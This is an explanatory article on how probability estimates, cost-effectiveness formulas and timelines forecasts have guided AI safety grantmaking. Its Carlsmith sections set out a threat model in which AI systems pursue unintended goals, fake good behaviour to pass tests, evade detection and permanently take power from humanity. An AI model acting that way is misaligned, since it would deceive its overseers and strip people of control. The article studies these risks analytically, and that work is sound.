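# How numerical estimates have influenced AI safety funding and prioritization

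## The calculation behind a risk-based grant

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropists have funded a good part of it since the 2000s, giving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at first and well over a billion in 2026. These donors are most concerned about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. There is no data on how often AI causes such a catastrophe or how often a grant prevents one, so a funder who wants to compare an AI safety grant with a shipment of malaria nets, or with another AI safety grant, has to rely on estimates.

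The basic estimate has four inputs:

> value per dollar = probability of catastrophe × fraction of that probability the grant removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe ÷ cost of the grant

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the absolute reduction in risk. These reductions are tiny, so funders usually count them in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The third input converts the reduction into something a donor cares about, most simply lives, and dividing by cost lets funders compare large and small grants.

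As a hypothetical example, suppose that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, that a $1 million grant reduces that probability by one ten-thousandth of its value, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The grant then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, or a tenth of a basis point. Multiplying that reduction by 8 billion gives 80,000 lives saved, which is 0.08 lives per dollar, or $12.50 per life. The 80,000 is an expected value, meaning the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody.

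The second input is a share of the risk, not a number of percentage points, so removing 1% of a 10% risk lowers it to 9.9%. It must also be the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar achieves, rather than the average effect of all spending so far. A field's early work may have been very valuable while the next dollar achieves little. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, describes the organisation's traditional practice as "marginalist", meaning that it tried to divide its money so that one more dollar would do about as much good in any of its programs. Under that approach, a grant is worth funding if it meets the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness the funder will accept.

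### Probabilities as betting odds

The 10% in the example is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something, rather than a frequency. It is usually defined by a bet. Someone whose probability is 10% regards $10 as the fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, so they would buy the ticket at $5 and sell it at $20. For human extinction the bet is only a thought experiment, because nobody would be alive to collect, and so a careless forecaster never loses money on it. The definition still gives "10%" a more specific meaning than "worth worrying about".

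A point estimate gives an input a single value, while a distribution spreads probability over all the values it might take. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* recounts that in 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. It used the term for systems that change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That estimate fixes one point on a distribution over arrival dates. The remaining probability could be concentrated in the 2040s or spread over centuries, and the difference matters to a funder deciding how fast to spend.

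Whether a funder uses the most likely value or the average for the fraction of risk removed can decide whether a grant goes ahead. Suppose a research project has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing one thousandth of the risk. The most likely value is zero, and a funder who put zero into the formula would turn the project down. Expected value requires the average, which is one ten-thousandth, as in the example above, and comes entirely from the less likely outcome.

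Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimated inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

### Who makes the grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving began making AI safety grants in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and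 $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 and mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Part-time recommenders judge the applications. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that twelve of them took part in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of that year's money at 86%. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs some funds of its own.

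The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers closed it in August 2026, partly because other grantmakers had set up large programs for the same kind of work, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds replaced it with the *Transformative AI Fund*, whose grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, operated for less than a year before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

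The fullest recent tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026. Its figures for the funders above that are still active, and for one large newcomer, are these:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
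| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund / Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The thirteen funders in the bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals somewhat overstate new money because some funders give to others on the list. Neither includes what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%. Much of that shift depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and as of November 1 the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it.

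Longview's running total for AI risk reduction since 2018 rose from $89 million at year-end to $266 million by June. The total comes from Longview's website, as reported in an earlier edition of the digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) posted in July.

### Eight lives per dollar

The sums were far smaller in October 2009, when Anna Salamon presented an early version of the calculation at the Singularity Summit in New York. The conference drew more than 800 people, according to Orban's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with making advanced AI safe, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". Here, that means a rough model that multiplies a few estimated inputs to give an expected benefit per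 dollar.

The New Atlantis (2009) reported two of the inputs: a 7% risk from AI, which its correspondent took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending, and about 7 billion lives at stake. After further steps, Salamon arrived at roughly 800 lives for half a day of a person's time. "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives," she added, with the same claim on the slide behind her. According to The New Atlantis, she concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

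Salamon's estimate of 800 lives saved per $100 works out to 12.5 cents per life. In the same year, GiveWell judged that VillageReach, a health charity, would probably save lives for under $1,000 each, which is about 8,000 times Salamon's figure.

On LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the institute, one commenter worked out what would have to be true for the figure of eight lives per dollar to hold. Eight lives out of 7 billion is a little over one in a billion, so each dollar must have about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting human extinction. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction, which implies a budget of around half a million dollars. The commenter left out diminishing returns and donation matching. If another donor adds a dollar for each one given, each donated dollar needs only half the one-in-a-billion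 chance.

A 1 in 2,000 chance is 0.05 percentage points, or about 1/140 of the 7%. Someone who accepted both of Salamon's figures would have to think that giving another half a million dollars to one small organisation would remove about 1/140 of all the danger from AI. At a constant rate, some $61 million would have removed all of it, and the funders in Manifund's list gave about nine times that amount in 2025. Nobody in the discussion claimed that the rate was constant, but returns would have to fall steeply after the first dollars for the estimate to have been right in 2009.

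Forum readers disagreed about the result. The commenter who had done the arithmetic thought 1 in 2,000 did not sound obviously crazy, but was more credit than an organisation should get merely for saying it was reducing extinction risk. Someone replied that the figure was consistent with their own estimates and doubted that any credible procedure could produce one ten or more times lower. Another person thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation that gave such a figure was probably wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raised a similar general objection to figures of this kind. Another reader planned to look into the claim and, if it proved true, donate to the institute.

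Working backwards is a useful check because few people have a feel for lives per dollar, while more can argue about whether half a million dollars buys a 1 in 2,000 chance of something. However, it provides no evidence that the chance is 1 in 2,000. People can hardly distinguish that chance from 1 in 200,000 by intuition, and the grant would be a hundred times less cost-effective if the lower figure were right.

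The figure resurfaced in 2013, when a critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted a one-line quotation attributing to Salamon the claim that donations to the institute save eight lives per dollar. Defenders objected that the critic had taken it out of context. Salamon had told the audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much," and had advised them to recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. One defender added that her number described the value of AI turning out well in general, not the value of donating to a single institute studying one route to that outcome.

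The complaint has some force, since the one-line version dropped every caveat, but it is weakened by Salamon's having gone on to say that the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might fall only about tenfold even if AI improved gradually (a "soft takeoff"). The person who objected to the missing context also rejected that claim of robustness. Salamon then replied that her estimate of what a donation achieves was now lower, though still high, that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. At least one critic thought none of this addressed the real fault, which was multiplying numbers out of thin air to reach a self-serving result.

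### What a funder can measure

Cost is the only one of the four inputs that a funder can look up in a document, and even cost is imprecise. A grant's dollar amount leaves out staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its work. Totals for the field also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient puts its 2025 AI safety giving at $351 million, while Manifund gets $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly.

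Estimating the value of avoiding a catastrophe involves both measurement and ethics. Demographers can count the people alive today, but whether to include people who might live later, and how much weight to give them, is a moral judgment. Including them can raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

The probability of catastrophe is a judgment, because the event has never happened and no record of similar events gives a rate. The fraction of that risk that a grant removes may be even harder to estimate. Global health charities work on deaths that researchers can count, and their early figures were still badly wrong. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer put the cost of saving a life at $200. That figure had proved wrong by 2011, and later estimates ran as high as $1,600. An AI safety funder has no deaths to count and cannot observe what would have happened without the grant.

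A funder may not even know whether a grant would raise or lower the risk. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 passage in which Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by pushing AI development towards states with lower safety standards. If regulation increased the risk, the fraction in the formula would be negative, and a larger grant for such regulation would do more harm than a smaller one.

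## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from about one in five million to more than three in four. People have reached them by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities, by judging the total directly, and by taking part in forecasting exercises that pay for accuracy and good arguments. Some estimates cover only human extinction, while others cover any existential catastrophe, including ones that people survive. The deadline for the catastrophe to occur also varies, from 2070 to 2120.

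### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known step-by-step estimate while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers only the danger that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend will take power from people, because power helps with almost any goal. He introduced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but presented the numbers as his own views.

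The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, which allowed him to multiply the probabilities.

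| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
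| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research. He left a 20% chance that incentives would be weak, because narrow, specialised programs might handle most of the work that seems to need a planning agent. He found the third premise hard to judge. Developers select systems by their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the systems' goals, so a system could pass its tests and misbehave later. But training hard against visible power-seeking might remove a lot of it, and a system would need an unusual set of incentives to fake good behaviour and would have to avoid detection.

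If dangerous systems look attractive, Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. He went no higher than 65% because smaller accidents might serve as warnings and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but that is still very far from humanity losing control of the world, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He had not thought much about the sixth premise.

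Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he left out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual premises. People still dispute which of the two estimates, if either, influenced Open Philanthropy's grants.

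His best guess for the original figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and using low and high probabilities for the premises gave overall estimates of about 1% and 40%. He published numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" is too vague for critics to dispute. With a number for each premise, someone who thinks AI progress will stall can lower the probability of the first premise and keep the rest.

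### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Twelve of them published probability estimates. The table gives their estimates for three of the argument's premises and their overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Feasible (1) | Safe systems much harder (3) | Permanent loss of power (5) | Overall |
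|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
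| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | no answer | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain little of this gap. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave nearly the same probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but disagreed about almost everything that would follow. Kokotajlo expected society to respond badly to any warnings it got. Thorstad wanted a better argument that such systems would seek power at all, and doubted that they could disempower people permanently. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct failures fairly easily with the help of other AI systems, and that any AI that escaped correction would probably have only slightly wrong values.

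The median of the twelve answers is a little under 3%, but their average is about 17%, and Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 85% of the sum. A funder who trusted all twelve reviewers equally would use the average in the formula, even though nine of them gave lower estimates. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, so neither figure measures what experts in general believe.

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments whose questions resolve within a few years. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's numbers for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). When asked for the overall probability, they gave a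 median of 1%.

Carlsmith said he had moved his estimates only slightly towards the forecasters', because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, he was unsure how well their record applied to events decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He also said the sixth premise is largely a moral question, on which a good forecasting record counts for less.

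### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when answering directly. Some of that gap could arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. But critics of the method would also expect such a gap.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). He criticises the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and assigned a 50% chance to each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

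People who imagine Trump passing four stages tend not to revise their view of how strong a candidate he is, as they would if they saw it happen, so the probabilities they give for the later stages are too low. People also prefer middling numbers to ones like 95%, which sound overconfident. With enough stages, these habits can make almost anything look improbable. Forecasters may also forget that an event can happen without every stage they listed.

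Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If a person is "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps, the final estimate tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format. He also thought the steps should describe survival rather than catastrophe, because survival may be the outcome that needs several things to go right. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions sound just as modest as Carlsmith's but leave a 22.5% chance of survival.

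Even a small bias can matter. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises his estimate from 5% to 12%.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous", defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) pointed out that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as his had been. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times and to update fully. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total.

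Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability, and stating it as one premise would only hide the reason. He had also tried a version of his own argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%. He admitted that this was weak support, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also conceded that he might need to raise his probability for the fifth premise, since much worse may already be likely in a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

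*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many routes to an outcome can also bias an estimate upward. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is then 40%. If the right figure for each were 1%, the total would be under 10%. An estimator can therefore push the answer up or down by choosing which outcome to split into parts. The multiple-stage objection is a good reason to suspect that the overall estimate of 5% was too low, but it does not supply a better number.

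### Direct judgments and surveys

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most influential direct estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He started from the view among AI researchers that AI had about an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly every task within the century. His estimate therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Ord warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

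A direct judgment avoids the bias from counting stages and can include considerations that do not fit into a chain of premises. But it is harder to criticise, because a reader who thinks the risk is 1 in 100 cannot tell which part of Ord's reasoning they reject.

Surveys draw on many people's judgment instead of one person's. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, randomly varying the wording of the questions. The median answer was 5% when they asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when they asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability should be no higher.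 Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The effect of format can be far larger among people who have not thought about the subject before. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, their median answer was 5% in percentages and 1 in 15 million in odds, a difference of almost six orders of magnitude. The two versions also came with different example probabilities, which may have caused part of the difference. In a discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee called the size of the effect surprising but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to converting odds. Nobody had tested either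 group. A commenter asked whether the often-quoted expert medians of a few percent would hold if experts answered in odds.

Surveys also have a selection problem because most researchers who receive them do not reply, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute held its own tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on a questionnaire. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other fields. The resulting report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, covers 59 main questions.

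Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their answers in separate teams, before the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could debate. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers could not reward accuracy about extinction in 2100 in the usual way, so for long-range questions they paid participants for accurately predicting each other's answers. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

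In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, with AI experts giving a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. When later asked to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, but only to about 1%.

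Participants barely changed their views over months of discussion, even though there was money for changing minds. Some have since said that there was little discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate across too many questions. Many of his colleagues assumed that recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely at it. Other participants described teammates who wrote almost nothing or gave plainly confused answers.

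The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. All participants had seen earlier estimates in the background material, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, and one participant suspected that people treated these as the most pessimistic answer a sensible person could give. If so, the tournament's forecasts were partly shaped by the estimates it was meant to check.

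The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The worried group cared most about whether alignment research (work on giving AI the intended goals) would succeed, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

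The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. So a good part of the dispute is about how soon AI could do great damage rather than whether it ever could.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 individual forecasts had known outcomes. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

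| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Training costs followed the same pattern. The median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. Forecasters with low estimates argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting back. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably already cost about $60 million to train. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, included a question on the most expensive run in its *Forecast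 2025 With Future Perfect* set. The question resolved at $178 million, about five times the superforecasters' median.

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Among all participants, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk, so the results give little reason to think the experts were also right about the danger.

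Even a generous reading of the Olympiad result moves the estimate only modestly. Suppose a funder starts out equally confident in the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which averages to 1.7%. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the funder therefore gives the experts' estimate 3.7 times as much weight, the average rises to about 2.4%. This also assumes that the group that is better at predicting AI progress is better at predicting how AI will affect people. The 2023 exercise gives some reason to doubt that, because questions about progress in AI capabilities would not have changed many participants' minds.

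The results undermine the argument that superforecasters deserve extra trust on AI because of their record. On the AI questions that can be checked so far, their record is worse than the experts'. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

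### Estimates since 2025

Most of these figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Participants in the tournament made their last revisions on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report finished in May 2023, and Grace and colleagues ran their survey later that year.

More recent evidence helps more in explaining why people disagree than in showing which estimate is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is a popular nickname for the probability of AI catastrophe. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find power useful, on which Carlsmith's argument depends.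 The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or worry could lead people to learn the arguments.

Some people building AI give higher estimates than any of the survey medians. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though he did not define that outcome precisely enough to compare his estimate with the tournament's.

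How much the choice between these estimates matters to a funder depends on which ones are compared. At a 10% risk, the hypothetical $1 million grant in the previous section cost $12.50 per life saved. With everything else unchanged, the cost per life rises to about $42 at the AI experts' 3% and $330 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both figures would still compare well with most health charities. At Thorstad's probability, the cost is over $6 million per life.

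The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 additional researchers, between existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was unlikely, but about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. In their final answers, they put nuclear war first only when the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion and imagine that nobody was yet spending anything. They seem to have thought that AI deserved less money in total than nuclear risk, but was further from having enough.

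## Forecasting when advanced AI arrives and how fast to spend

To plan its spending, a funder also needs to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. A grant that first produces results in 2045 can't help prevent a catastrophe in 2032, and money spent in a hurry may be wasted if the danger is fifty years away. Researchers call these forecasts timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI with a given level of ability will exist.

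Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known timelines forecast of the early 2020s, usually called the "biological anchors" report. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she asked readers not to share its charts widely, saying the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Biological anchors

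Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. This is a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were in use. She measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that she started by estimating the human brain's processing power. If each synapse does the equivalent of one to ten operations when it fires, and fires about once a second, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (a camera is bulkier than an eye), so she assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times the brain's processing power.

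That is the compute needed to run the model. Training it takes far more, and Cotra used six "anchors" to guess how much more. The table gives the median and weight for each, as reported in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022).

| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
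| Short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback comes within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network needs if it has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

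The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the largest of these amounts would not be enough.

The three "horizon" anchors receive most of the weight in the forecast. Larger networks need more training examples, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). The length of each example depends on how soon feedback arrives. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets a result. If a transformative model has to train on tasks that take months, each example requires millions of times more computation than predicting a word.

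Cotra then estimated when these amounts of computation would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, with both trends eventually leveling off. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two to two and a half years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output.

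At one doubling or halving every two and a half years, each trend contributes a factor of about 1,000 over 25 years. Together, they make a training run that was a billion times too expensive in 2025 affordable in 2050. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that lies below what a developer could afford that year. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

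### Changing the inputs

In her interview with Filan, Cotra changed some of the inputs in her spreadsheet and read out the results. With no algorithmic progress, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. If spending doubled every year, it rose to 25%. Giving all six anchors equal weight hardly moved the median but made a large difference to the probability for the next five or ten years. She said those years mattered more to Open Philanthropy than later ones.

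*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the persuasion tournament. Of the inputs the tournament covered, growth in spending on computation accounted for the largest share of the difference in results. The paper still leans toward ignoring the tournament's figures, because the forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong.

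Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report, changed the spreadsheet's inputs to values he found more plausible and got a median near 2030. The same model therefore gave two dates twenty years apart, and a funder would plan very differently for each.

Yudkowsky objected that someone who already expects advanced AI around 2030 will choose inputs that give 2030, so the model adds only an appearance of rigour. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

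Both could be right about different parts of the model. Price trends and spending are measurable, and a forecaster who looks them up may be surprised. The weights on the anchors are much closer to what Yudkowsky described, and Cotra called choosing them the "most subjective and fraught part". *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo later kept the framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the computation required, and it describes that quantity as the hard part of the problem.

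In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

### Davidson's two models

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast without assuming anything about how AI works. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can, at no greater cost.

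His method treats each year as an attempt that might have succeeded. In its simplest version, it comes to roughly this:

> probability of AGI in the next *m* years ≈ *m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m*)

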